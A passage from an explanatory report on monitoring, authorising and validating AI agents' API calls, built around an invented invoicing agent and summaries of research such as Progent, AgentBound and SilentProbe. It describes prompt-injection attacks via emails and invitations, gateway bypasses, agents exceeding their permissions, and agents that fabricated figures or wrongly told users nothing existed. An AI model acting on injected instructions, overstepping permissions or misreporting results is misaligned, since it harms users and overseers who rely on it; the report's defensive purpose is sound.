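Random forest and XGBoost are ensembles of decision trees, a much simpler method than a graph network. They used only the average and maximum of each content feature over a session, without the links. The graph therefore contributed little, and nearly all the useful information was in the text of the calls.

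These scores come from tests in which no task appeared in both the training and the test data. Researchers often divide sessions at random instead, and Zavrak found that this raised the AUROC from 0.640 to 0.898 with metadata and from 0.891 to 0.992 with content. With only 80 tasks, a random division puts sessions from the same task in both the training and the test data. The detector can then identify a task by its tools and repeat the label it learned for that task, without learning anything about attacks. Such a score would overstate how well the detector would work for Firm 7, whose agent will meet tasks that were not in the training data.

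The weak result for metadata is partly due to the attacks in RAS-Eval, which mostly change the text of calls rather than the choice of tools. An attack that made an agent delete records or read a thousand of them would show up in metadata too.

The strong result for content may be inflated, because all the attacks in RAS-Eval targeted a single model while the benign sessions came from eight. A detector could have learned to recognise that model's writing style rather than the attacks. Zavrak ruled this out for metadata but not for content. On ATBench, where sessions are shorter and the attacks subtler, the best AUROC was only 0.784.

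Call D resembles the attacks that were hardest for Zavrak's detectors to catch. When an attacker changed only a tool's inputs, for example by swapping one file path for another, a graph network with content features caught 37% of cases, compared with 87% when the outputs changed as well. Replacing invoice 12 with invoice 90 changes the text even less than a new file path does.

### Ten harmful calls in a million

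A detector that works well in a test can still produce alerts that are nearly all false. Suppose an API receives a million calls a day, ten of them harmful, and a detector flags 90% of the harmful calls and 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones.

The share of alerts that are true is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of calls that are harmful, r is the share of harmful calls that the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. With p at 0.00001, about one alert in 1,100 is true. At two minutes per alert, reading all the alerts would take more than 40 people a full working day. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000.

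The published detectors fall far short of that. Zavrak reports that XGBoost caught 92.7% of the attacks in RAS-Eval and wrongly flagged 7.1% of benign sessions. These figures are for whole sessions, but at that rate a million benign sessions would produce 71,000 false alarms. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem, because it doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. In RAS-Eval, attacks make up 86% of the sessions.

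Zavrak also cites a false-alarm rate of 66.7% from Del Rosario's work, but that test had only 15 benign runs, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 38% and 88%. The detector called 10 of the runs malicious and the other five suspicious. Zavrak's comparison lists the method as decision trees, but Del Rosario used a language model fine-tuned on data that was about 90% attack-focused. The model had evidently learned to flag any series of steps. For example, it labelled as data theft a routine sequence that queries a database, makes a PDF and emails the report.

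In a comparison by Dubey, fixed checks raised fewer false alarms than a learned monitor. The monitor caught 54% of failed runs and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy ones. The fixed checks, which recompute an agent's stated total from the tool results it received, caught 60% of failed runs and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. Another check, which tests whether each tool's result has a form that the tool can return, flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. Its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.16%, or 1,600 per million healthy runs. Dubey studied malfunctions such as loops and invented figures, not attacks, and recomputing a total works only for tasks that produce one.

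Examining fewer calls also helps. If all ten harmful calls are among 10,000 that change or delete something, running the same detector on only those gives 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, which one person could read in a morning. But this would miss harmful reads, including call E if the agent is copying a customer list.

### What logging costs

Storage is the smallest expense of logging. At five kilobytes per entry, a million calls a day produce five gigabytes of logs, or less than two terabytes a year.

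Privacy is a harder problem. Invoices contain names, addresses and debts, and a log of arguments and responses copies them to a second place that Firm 7 must protect. Zavrak acknowledges that where privacy rules forbid inspecting content, metadata, which gave an AUROC of 0.64, may be the only option. A firm could keep full content for a few weeks and only metadata after that, but the agents' activity in March came to light in September, by which time investigators would have found little of its content left.

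Staff have to read alerts, correct the schema and retrain learned monitors, and they may also have to label examples. A graph network trained with all the labels in RAS-Eval reached an AUROC of 0.944, but with 10% of the labels it reached only 0.800. Training it first on benign sessions alone didn't make up the difference. Firm 7 is unlikely to have hundreds of recorded attacks on its own agent.

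Alerts can also come too late. Dubey's monitor takes less than a millisecond per step, but it works best when it can observe nine or more steps after something goes wrong. Zavrak's detectors classify a session only once it is over, and an alert about call C arrives after the invoice has been sent.

The most reliable alert for call D would also come only after the reminder had been sent. If the invoicing service added each invoice's owner to its log, a one-line rule could flag every call where the owner differs from the caller's account. But the service could also look up the owner before it sends the reminder, and refuse the call if the two don't match.

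## The case for authorising every call

Authorising a call means checking that the caller has permission to make it. For example, an invoicing service might look up who owns invoice 90 and refuse to send a reminder about it for Firm 7, which doesn't own it. The argument for doing this on every call, in software outside the model, is that a request doesn't reliably show why the agent made it. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), which tests security checks for MCP tools, gives three possible reasons for a call: a tool's description recommended it, a document contained a hidden instruction, or a user asked for it. None of these shows that the caller has permission, and even a genuine user may ask for something they have no right to.

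An operator can write limits into the model's instructions, or choose a model trained to rank its user's wishes above text in an email. Surapani and colleagues accept that such training reduces the number of unauthorised calls that models propose. But it only makes each attack less likely to succeed, and an attacker can keep trying. If a planted instruction works 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 50 emails has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A rule in ordinary code, by contrast, returns the same decision for the same call every time.

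Under complete mediation, a long-standing principle of computer security, a system should check every access rather than trust a caller it has admitted once. This matters more with agents because they choose their calls as they go.

### Identity, permission and scopes

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation decides whether that caller may carry out a particular operation on a particular record. In the PocketOS deletion, Railway's server authenticated the caller but had no narrower permission to check than access to the whole account.

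Many services grant permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program access to an account without sharing their password. The user approves one or more scopes, and an authorisation server issues a token that carries them. Suppose the invoicing service offers `invoices.read` and `invoices.write`. The reminder agent needs `invoices.write` because sending a reminder adds to the invoice's history. That scope might also cover waiving a fee (call B) and deleting an invoice (call C), so it is too coarse to permit only reminders.

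The service could add a narrower scope, `reminders.send`, which would block the deletion. That scope would still allow the reminder about another firm's invoice (call D), because a scope specifies a kind of operation, not a particular record. Surapani and colleagues add that ordinary scopes don't limit the number of calls or expire when the task ends.

Two newer mechanisms help somewhat. Rich Authorization Requests, a published extension to OAuth, lets a program request permission in structured detail, such as permission to send one reminder for invoice 12. Services still need a shared vocabulary for those details, and something has to translate an instruction like "chase the unpaid bills" into it. MCP's July 2026 release lets an agent start with few scopes and request more when an operation needs them, but the added permissions are still only as specific as the scopes themselves.

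### Roles, attributes and relationships

Under role-based access, a caller's permissions depend on its job. The invoicing service might let anyone with the role "reminder sender" send reminders. Roles are easy to administer, but calls A and D involve the same role and the same operation, so a role check can't distinguish between them.

Attribute-based access depends on facts about the caller, the record and the circumstances, such as whether an invoice is unpaid. Relationship-based access depends on how the caller is connected to the record. For example, Firm 7 may act on invoice 12 because it owns the invoice, and an outside accountant may read it because Firm 7 has hired her. Call D needs an object-level check, which tests whether the caller may act on the particular record in the call.

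Attributes are useful only if they come from a trustworthy source. Surapani and colleagues point out that when the software around an agent can't reliably supply a call's purpose, a rule about purpose either blocks too many calls or relies on information from the model it is supposed to control. They conclude that agents need several of these access models together.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with wide authority that is misled into using it for someone who lacks that authority. An MCP server can easily become one. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes a setup where the MCP server holds the credentials for the systems behind it, and those systems receive operations only from that server.

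Suppose the invoicing service runs one MCP server for all its customers, with a credential that covers every account. Firm 7's agent asks the server to send a reminder about invoice 90, which belongs to another firm. The server forwards the request under its own credential, the API confirms that this credential covers invoice 90, and the other firm's customer receives the reminder. The API checked the MCP server's permissions instead of Firm 7's. To prevent this, the MCP server has to pass on Firm 7's identity or check for itself that Firm 7 owns the invoice.

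The agent can also be the confused deputy, as in an example from Surapani and colleagues. A user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. For this task, the assistant has permission only to read that week's calendar. When it tries to read the salary record, the authorisation check blocks the call because the HR system lies outside the task. The check also blocks the email. This works even if the software doesn't recognise the planted request as an attack, provided the permissions are narrow enough for this one task. If the assistant had standing permission to read HR records and send email, both calls could go through.

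Capability systems remove an agent's wide authority by giving it unforgeable references, each of which permits a particular action on a particular record, such as sending a reminder about invoice 12. An agent without a reference to invoice 90 has no authority over that invoice to misuse. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies this approach from the user through to the final tool.

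### A policy for the invoicing API

A policy for Firm 7's agent could combine these kinds of access in three rules:

```
permit reading an invoice
    if the caller's account owns the invoice

permit sending a reminder
    if the caller's account owns the invoice
    and the invoice is unpaid
    and the request has no field except "channel"

forbid reading an invoice
    if the caller has already read 200 invoices in the past hour
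```

Two principles complete the policy. The software denies any call that no rule permits, and a prohibition overrides every permission.

| Call | Result | What decides it | Without that |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reminder for invoice 12 | Permitted | The reminder rule | Firm 7's customer gets no reminder |
| B: the same, with `waive_fee` | Denied | The condition on fields | The API receives the undeclared field |
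| C: deletion of invoice 12 | Denied | Denial by default | The invoice disappears |
| D: reminder for invoice 90 | Denied | The condition on ownership | Another firm's customer gets a demand |
| E: thousandth read in an hour | Denied | The prohibition | The agent keeps reading |

Call C is the only harmful call that the policy's author didn't have to anticipate, because the default stops it as long as it passes through the place where the software applies the policy. The policy denies the others only because somebody thought to compare owners, read the fields or count the reads.

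Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, follows the same two principles. The agent gateway in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore service can check a tool call and its arguments against Cedar policies before forwarding it. Rule order doesn't matter in Cedar, so adding a broad permission later can't accidentally cancel a prohibition. This is a drawback in call E if Firm 7 needs a thousand reads for a year-end reconciliation, because a new permission won't help and somebody has to change the prohibition itself.

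To apply this policy, the software has to take the owner and payment status from the invoicing service's records. It has to take the number of reads from a running count, because Cedar evaluates each request without a record of earlier ones.

### When no rule matches

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, present a program that runs agents and checks each call that the model proposes. Its published procedure takes these decisions in order:

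1. Deny the call if it fails a built-in safety check.
2. Deny it if the agent is in read-only mode and the tool isn't marked as read-only.
3. Deny it if it matches a prohibition for the current run.
4. Otherwise, follow the first matching rule set by the host, meaning the application that uses Agentao. The rule can allow the call, deny it or ask for confirmation.
5. If no host rule matches, follow the first matching rule for the agent's current mode.
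6. If there is still no match, ask for confirmation if the tool is marked as requiring it. Otherwise, allow the call.

The last step differs from Cedar's default. Jin and colleagues describe the procedure as conservative, and Agentao does reject malformed calls and unknown tools. But suppose a developer registers a tool called `delete_invoice` and forgets to mark it as requiring confirmation. In a mode that permits changes, Agentao lets the agent delete the invoice if no rule mentions the tool and the built-in checks don't cover it. To deny by default, a host has to add a final rule that denies everything else.

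The order of the host's rules also matters. If "allow all invoice operations" comes before "deny deletions", Agentao never reaches the second rule. Prohibitions for a particular run avoid this problem because Agentao checks them earlier.

One of Jin and colleagues' case studies shows how a rule can depend on the model it is meant to restrain. An agent drafts replies to customer support tickets, and an example policy lets it send a reply if the call's `confidence` value is at least 0.9. The model supplies that value itself. An injected instruction that makes the model send a harmful reply could also make it set `confidence` to 0.95. The case studies illustrate the design, but Jin and colleagues didn't measure how well it prevents harm.

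### Experiments with Progent and AgentBound

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) measured attacks. Its system checks each call's tool name and arguments against a list of rules, applies prohibitions before permissions, and blocks any call that no rule covers.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The task is to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. At that point the rules allow Slack messages to the user but no outgoing email, so Progent blocks the forwarding and returns an error. The agent then posts the summary.

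Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Betser and colleagues also used, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent and five attack templates, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed ordinary tasks at about the same rate as without Progent. In the AgentDojo tests, people wrote some general rules and a language model wrote the rest for each task. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, which Progent isn't designed to stop.

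An earlier version of the *Progent* paper compares Progent with a defence that chose a set of tools for each task but ignored the tools' arguments. That defence let more attacks through and reduced task completion more. When the harm lies in an argument, such a defence has to block the whole tool or allow all of its uses. Firm 7 would face that choice with `send_reminder`, which the agent uses for both call A and call D.

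The GPT-4o version in these tests dates from August 2024, so we can learn little about current models from the attack rates without a defence. Some models of the time were already harder to mislead, such as Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, which had an attack success rate on AgentDojo of 6.8% without Progent and 0.5% with it. Authorisation is still needed even when models resist injected text better, because agents also overstep their permissions when there is no attacker, as they did in Cao and colleagues' tests.

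*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applies permissions to MCP servers instead of individual calls. Each server has a manifest that lists general capabilities, such as reading files or using the network, much like an Android app's permissions. The user then approves specific folders and addresses. AgentBound runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that blocks access to everything else.

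In tests on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped nine attacks, including one in which a maps server secretly switched to an attacker's address. The attacks in five servers got through. One altered the destination of cryptocurrency transfers in calls to a permitted service, and another inserted commands into a database query that the server needed to make. The tests didn't measure how many ordinary tasks an agent could still complete.

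AgentBound added an average of 0.6 milliseconds to each operation on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds on a Linux machine. Starting a server took a few hundred milliseconds longer. But AgentBound's permissions would be too broad for Firm 7, because they could restrict an MCP server to the invoicing API's address, and all five calls go to that address.

### Seven requirements and their gaps

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for authorising agents' calls. They compare the requirements with ten families of existing mechanisms, drawing on 89 sources up to mid-2026.

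| Requirement | Meaning | What current mechanisms leave unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Trace each call to the person behind it | The trail breaks between organisations |
| Explicit delegation | State the permitted operations, records, recipients, period and purpose | No shared way to express an everyday task in checkable form |
| Narrowing | Never pass on more authority than one received | A recipient on another system can't verify the narrowing |
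| Limits on combined information | Restrict what an agent can learn by joining permitted results | No mechanism sets such a limit for a task |
| Validity in time | End permission when the task ends or changes | Tokens expire by the clock |
| Enforcement during the run | Let an independent check stop any call | No standard ensures that every call meets a check |
| Tamper-resistant records | Preserve evidence of who authorised what | Organisations can't readily match their records |

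The limit on combined information is the least developed of the seven, and no family of mechanisms scored better than "partial" on it. Firm 7's agent is allowed to read each of the firm's invoices, but after reading them all it could work out which customers are running short of money, which no single invoice shows. The cap of 200 reads an hour would slow this down but not prevent it.

Research has made the most progress on enforcement during the run. Progent and AgentBound both check actions before they take effect, so the main gaps left are adoption and standards.

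Two of the review's authors rated the mechanisms independently. They disagreed on nine of the 70 ratings and settled these by discussion. The review presents the seven requirements as a proposal and doesn't claim that the list is complete. It also says that an organisation with one agent and a fixed set of tools can start with attribution, enforcement and records. Firm 7 has one agent, but its calls go to another company. The invoicing service receives Firm 7's key but no evidence of which clerk asked for the reminder.

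### Costs and failures

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on complete and correct rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Progent includes tools that check value types and find overlapping conditions, but these would not detect that Firm 7 had forgotten the ownership condition, because a reminder rule is well formed without it.

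An ownership rule can also fail if it compares the invoice's owner with an account number that the agent fills in on each request. In call D, the agent could supply the other firm's number and pass the check. The rule has to take the account from the credential, which the agent can't edit.

Software can draft permissions, but people still need to review them. Bühler and colleagues used language models to generate manifests for 296 popular MCP servers for about $99. They report that the servers' developers judged the manifests 80.9% accurate. That figure is based on only about 21 verdicts, because 74% of the 96 development teams they contacted didn't reply and a few were still discussing the result.

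Two researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests matched theirs exactly for 28 servers. The other 20 had 29 differences in total, and 23 of these were capabilities missing from the generated manifests. When anything unlisted is denied by default, a missing capability blocks something the server needs to do.

Strict rules for individual calls cause false denials too. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* reports that permissions based on a reference solution to a task can block legitimate variations in a call's parameters. Firm 7 would have this problem if its policy allowed reminders only by email and a customer asked for text messages.

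However, the same tests showed that authorising a single call can't reveal sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to an approved destination. For example, if `send_reminder` accepted a free-text message, the agent could include another customer's debts in it, and a rule that checked only the invoice's owner would permit the call.

Tokens can outlast the work they were meant for. If a clerk cancels the reminders at 10:05 and the agent's token is valid until 11:00, the agent keeps its access for another 55 minutes. But a very short-lived token may expire halfway through a long task, and the agent must then get permission again. Surapani and colleagues suggest limiting the number of uses as well as the time. For example, a token that allows one reminder about invoice 12 stops working once the agent has sent that reminder.

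Latency is a smaller concern. Checking a call against a few rules takes little time compared with the seconds a language model may need to choose the call. The ownership check needs a database lookup, but the service must look up the invoice anyway before sending a reminder.

The condition on fields would probably need the most upkeep in Firm 7's policy. If the invoicing service adds an optional `language` field, the policy will deny every reminder that uses it until somebody changes the rule. A larger policy would need a similar condition for every endpoint, and its author would have to copy lists of fields already in the API's schema.

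## The case for validating every request

Validating a request means checking its form against the API's schema and rejecting it if the two don't match. The schema already lists the permitted fields, so nobody has to copy them into a policy. The program that does this, a validator, needs no database or second model, so the check takes very little compute, and it produces the same result every time. When the validator rejects a call, it can identify the field at fault, and the agent can often correct the call and continue.

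Twilio, which sells messaging APIs, recommends in *Rogue Agents* that developers treat a language model like a web browser, as a client that the server can't trust. In Twilio's own agent product, the model receives a schema for each tool, and the software checks the model's input against it. Twilio also warns of a shop whose agent lets someone buy a truck for $1. Checking that the price is a valid number wouldn't catch this, so the shop's server has to look up the real price.

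### A schema for the reminder call

MCP tools describe their inputs in JSON Schema, a language for specifying what data a program accepts. OpenAPI, a common format for web API specifications, uses a version of the same language. An input schema for Firm 7's `send_reminder` tool could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "invoice": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
    "channel": { "type": "string",
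                 "enum": ["email", "sms", "letter"] }
  },
  "required": ["invoice", "channel"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

| Keyword | Rule in this schema | Input that fails |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | The invoice number is a whole number | "twelve" |
| `minimum` | The invoice number is at least 1 | -12 |
| `enum` | The channel is one of three words | "e-mail" |
| `required` | Both fields are present | A call with no channel |
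| `additionalProperties` | There are no other fields | `waive_fee` |

Another keyword, `pattern`, restricts text to a certain form. If the service numbered its invoices like INV-0012, the pattern could be `^INV-[0-9]{4}$`. The *object* page of JSON Schema's official guide warns that an expression without the `^` and `$` can match anywhere in a text. Without them, the text "INV-0012 and INV-0090" would pass.

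Call A has invoice 12 and the channel "email", so it passes every rule. Call B has the same two fields plus `waive_fee`, which is not listed under `properties`. Because `additionalProperties` is false, the validator rejects the call.

Without the `additionalProperties` line, call B would pass, because JSON Schema allows extra fields by default. For a tool that takes no inputs, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends a closed schema, which rejects undeclared fields, but also permits an open one, which accepts any fields the model adds.

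### Errors that an agent can correct

A model can correct a rejected call only if it receives the reason. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has protocol errors, which the agent's software may not pass to the model, and tool execution errors, which it should. MCP's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* explains why invalid inputs now count as tool execution errors. When a user gave only a day and a month for a flight, the coding program Cursor typically sent a date in 2024. The model never received the reason for the rejection, and Cursor sent the same request three times.

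Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, compares two versions of a tool for an invented bank, where transfers above $10,000 need a compliance code. One version states this rule only in the tool's description, while the other encodes it in the schema with the keywords `if` and `then`. Both reject a transfer of $12,500 without a code. The first returns the error "transfer rejected", and the agent gives up. The second returns an error that names the missing field, and the agent copies the code from the user's request and completes the transfer. Caldeira left the code out of the first attempt because a capable model will often include it without being corrected. The example doesn't measure how often such repairs succeed.

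*Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), recommends reporting every invalid field at once. Otherwise an agent that made three mistakes may need three more calls to fix them all. The draft also suggests a field that shows the agent whether resending the same request could work.

### Where to apply the schema

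Engineers can apply a schema while the model writes a call, at a gateway or at the API server.

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that lets a language model write only tokens (small pieces of text) that keep a tool call valid. If a booking tool needs a whole number of passengers, the model has to write 2 instead of "two". Anthropic says this removes the need to validate calls and retry them.

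That holds for only some of the rules in a schema. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a similar feature that doesn't support `minimum`, `maximum` or limits on text length, so a model could still request invoice -12. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* says that a response can also fail to match the schema if the model refuses to answer or reaches its length limit. The setting has no effect on requests the agent sends from a command line, and the invoicing service can't check whether Firm 7 has turned it on.

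The agent's software can also check a call after the model writes it. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a "schema gate" for small language models. The gate holds back an invalid call, sends a list of its missing fields, wrong types and disallowed values to a repair step, and then checks the repaired call. This keeps failed calls from filling the conversation with error messages that could confuse the model later.

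A gateway can check requests from any agent that goes through it. Cloudflare's *Schema validation* describes a service that compares requests with an OpenAPI schema that the customer uploads. The service only flags violations unless the customer adds a rule to block them, and requests to endpoints outside the schema need a separate rule. It checks the structure of JSON and web form data, but if the schema also permits other formats, it lets those through unchecked. An agent could then get an undeclared field past the gateway by sending it as XML, if the server reads XML.

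The server can check things that no schema can express. For example, JSON Schema can require a departure date to be formatted as a date, but not to be in the future. The server also receives every request, but many servers barely check their inputs.

### Requests that fail silently

A silent failure occurs when a server doesn't understand part of a request but reports success anyway. In *SilentProbe*, Li and colleagues found another silent failure in the people-search service that ignored the company size "51-200". A search for `vp` at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people. The same search with `vice_president` returned none, but the status code still indicated success, so an agent couldn't tell from the reply that it had used the wrong word.

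Li and colleagues first looked at how often API specifications contain rules that could catch such mistakes. They examined 721,320 parameters, or input fields, in 2,501 public OpenAPI documents. Only 15.2% of the parameters declared a constraint that software could check, defined as an `enum`, a `pattern`, a standard format such as a date, or a numeric bound. In 40.1% of the documents, at least one constraint appeared only in the prose descriptions.

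Not all of the other 84.8% of parameters are defective, since some, such as a customer's name, have no list of permitted values to declare. A cautious search for constraints stated only in prose found them in at most 2.4% of parameters. The true share is probably higher, because the search could not find rules that the documentation never mentions.

### The three-call probe

A single reply rarely reveals a silent failure, so Li and colleagues made three calls for each field they tested: one without the field, one with a valid value and one with a malformed value. They compared the number of results and the first five records.

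| Result of the malformed call | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| An error | The gateway or server rejected the value |
| The same as with the valid value | The server understood the value anyway |
| Nothing, although the valid value finds records | The server searched for a term it doesn't use |
| The same as without the field | The server ignored the field |
| Anything else | The server read the value as something different |

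The search for `vice_president` falls in the third row, and the company size "51-200" in the fourth. The researchers created malformed values by applying fixed rules to valid ones, such as changing the capitalisation, making a word plural or substituting a synonym.

Live data can change between calls. One query returned 3,216,043 records and then 3,216,042, so the researchers repeated the call without the field to measure this drift. They excluded 42 of the 135 fields because even a valid value did not change the results. Some of those servers may ignore the field, in which case the published failure rate is too low.

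After these and other exclusions, 219 malformed calls to services from 27 vendors remained. Among those that the servers did not handle as intended, all 111 that broke a machine-checkable constraint produced an error. Of the 61 that broke a constraint stated only in prose, 44 failed silently.

The perfect score is little evidence about the vendors themselves, because the researchers reached every vendor through Monid, a service that offers many companies' APIs through one account. Monid's own validator rejected 110 of the 111 calls before they reached a vendor. The experiment shows that a gateway can enforce the rules it has been given. The 44 silent failures are more informative because they show what vendors' servers often do when a bad value gets past the gateway.

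Monid's validator named the field and its permitted values in all 113 of its rejections. All 14 rejections by vendors contained only the words "Invalid input: HTTP 400", so an agent would have to guess what to fix.

### What twelve models did

Li and colleagues asked twelve models in ordinary English to do tasks such as finding people who work in human resources at US companies. The search service's `department` field accepted eighteen terms, but its description gave only one as an example, "executive". The service accepted `hr` but returned nothing for `human_resources`, and listed security staff under `it`.

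Every model guessed the `department` value wrong, in 88 of 88 calls. For two other fields, whose descriptions spelled out the accepted terms, only 9 of 178 calls failed silently. Listing the accepted `department` terms in an `enum` reduced that field's failures to 0 of 89. Across the fields tested, the models still sent a value outside the declared list in 3 of 395 calls, which a validator would catch.

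The researchers also let the agents finish their tasks and answer the user. In 94 runs, the last search returned no results. In 41% of these, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. One answer read, "There are no people who work in human resources at US companies." Only 11 agents tried another value, and none found an accepted one. One went from "information security" to "security" to "cybersecurity", but never tried `it`. Another dropped the filter and received 42,619,384 records of every kind of worker.

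The 88 failures all involve one field from one vendor. On two other vendors' APIs, no model's search wrongly returned no results. One of these APIs had an undocumented language field, but every model could supply the standard codes, such as `en` for English. Hidden vocabularies cause trouble mainly when a model can't guess the accepted values.

The endpoints weren't a random sample. They were all read-only, cost at most two cents a call and were available through Monid, which belongs to an organisation the researchers are affiliated with. Li and colleagues disclose this and say that the findings reflect badly on Monid's vendors rather than well on Monid. Still, a test in which Monid's validator stops 110 bad calls is good publicity for Monid. The survey of public specifications doesn't depend on Monid.

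### Misnamed filters

Researchers without that connection found similar behaviour. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs, such as databases of genes and proteins. Ten ignored at least one plausible but wrong filter name and returned the count for the unfiltered search, which was up to 691 times too large.

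They also gave seven open-weight models counting questions on nine public APIs. With correct documentation, the agents answered 92.1% correctly. When the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation, the agents gave a wrong count in 89.8% of runs and a correct one in 3.5%. Adding a check that rejected any parameter missing from the API's published list cut wrong answers to 21.0% and raised correct ones to 70.8%. The agents evidently recovered from most rejections, which is stronger evidence for correctable errors than Caldeira's demonstration.

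Three newer models, from the GPT-5.6 family, also gave wrong counts in 57.8% of runs. The rate fell to 8.9% with the researchers' full system, which includes the parameter check.

Checking field names against a list can't catch every mistake. Most of the remaining errors involved APIs that put all their filters into one search string, which a schema defines only as text. The check also failed when the documentation gave the wrong format for a date, because the field's name was still correct. In that test, every answer was wrong with the check, compared with 97.1% without it. To catch these mistakes, Dip and colleagues repeated the search with a different date and treated the answer as suspect if the count stayed the same. This cut wrong answers to 20.0%, mostly because the agents then declined to give a number.

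### Writing the missing rules

Anyone who knows the accepted values can add an `enum` in one line. The invoicing service can copy the values from its own code, and programs that generate specifications from code often include them. Firm 7 would have to guess the values. Li and colleagues recovered vendors' vocabularies by trying one term after another, and warn that their lists may be incomplete.

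Suppose the service keeps the fields common to all its requests in one schema and combines it with the reminder schema using the keyword `allOf`. If the reminder schema is closed with `additionalProperties`, the validator accepts only the fields declared alongside that keyword, so it rejects every common field. With the newer keyword `unevaluatedProperties`, the validator also accepts fields declared in the combined schemas.

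But not every validator supports the newer keywords. MCP's July 2026 release uses the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, which has `unevaluatedProperties` and the `if` and `then` in Caldeira's example. Cloudflare follows OpenAPI 3.0, which has none of these keywords. The service might therefore have to write a rule twice or leave part of it to the server. A formal internet standard may reduce such differences, but IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026) is an early draft and is not yet meant to replace the versions in use.

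A closed schema has no effect unless the software enforces it. When Li and colleagues sent an undeclared field to five endpoints through Monid, one request failed with an error, while the other four endpoints ignored the field and returned normal results. Monid's validator was strict about declared values but not about undeclared names, so a misspelt filter could still pass.

### Stale schemas

A schema goes stale when the API changes and the schema doesn't. If the invoicing service adds WhatsApp reminders but doesn't update the `enum`, a validator will reject every WhatsApp reminder. A model restricted to the old list might choose "sms" instead, sending the customer a message that nobody asked for.

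Li and colleagues saw something similar in a car search. Its documentation listed the conditions "used or new", but the service also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, models chose `used` in all 23 calls and received 21 plausible but wrong results. The three-call probe can't detect this mistake, because `used` is a valid value. An `enum` that included `cpo` fixed it, but an `enum` copied from the incomplete documentation would have made the right call impossible.

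A stale schema can also accept invalid requests. If the service renames `channel` to `method`, a validator with the old schema still passes `channel`, and the server may ignore it. Agents can keep using an old schema even after the service corrects it, because the Model Context Protocol lets their software store a tool list for a set time, which is five minutes in the specification's example.

A guide on freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, argues that an outdated specification is worse than none because it makes agents confidently wrong. Dip and colleagues' experiment with changed filter names shows how much damage one wrong word can do. But they didn't test agents without documentation, so the experiment doesn't show that having none would be better.

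Generating the schema from the service's request-handling code could prevent much of this. Caldeira suggests running a strict schema on a separate route beside the old one and comparing the results before switching over. Cloudflare likewise advises customers to review flagged requests before blocking them. Without such checks, a stale schema may go unnoticed until customers stop receiving reminders.

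### Well-formed harmful requests

A wrong value that fits the schema can do more damage than one that causes an error, because an error gives the agent a reason to look again. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports tests in which a single wrong but valid argument raised agents' error rate by 22.0 percentage points on average, and by 44.7 points when the altered call ran without an error.

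*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) compared tool descriptions in prose with schemas containing the same information. The schemas led to fewer malformed calls, but not fewer valid calls that were wrong for the task. This was a pilot with one very small model, which completed none of its tasks under any condition, so it is weak evidence about the agents that companies use now.

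Passing validation doesn't give the caller permission either. In Caldeira's bank example, the schema contains the compliance code, so anyone who reads the schema can supply it. Caldeira calls the code a placeholder and says a real bank would verify the approval on its server.

At Firm 7, a gateway or server that enforces a closed schema stops call B, the reminder with `waive_fee`. The agent can then drop the field and send an ordinary reminder, but it still has to tell the customer that the late fee stands.

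Whether call C, the deletion, goes through depends on how the gateway treats unknown routes. The invoicing schema declares no delete operation, so there are no fields to compare, and a gateway set up like Cloudflare's lets the request through unless somebody has added the rule for undeclared endpoints. *API Guardian*, a similar product from bunny.net, allows only requests that match the defined structure when in blocking mode, but in logging mode it would record the deletion and let it through.

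Calls D and E have a valid form, so both pass, as they did with the alert rule for off-schema calls.

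## Who should hold the control: the API's owner or the agent's operator

In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI agent had removed a stranger from the waitlist for a gym class. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's accounts and tools. Its user, Andrew Bird, writes in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that the model was Claude Opus 4.6 and that he wanted help booking classes that fill up fast.

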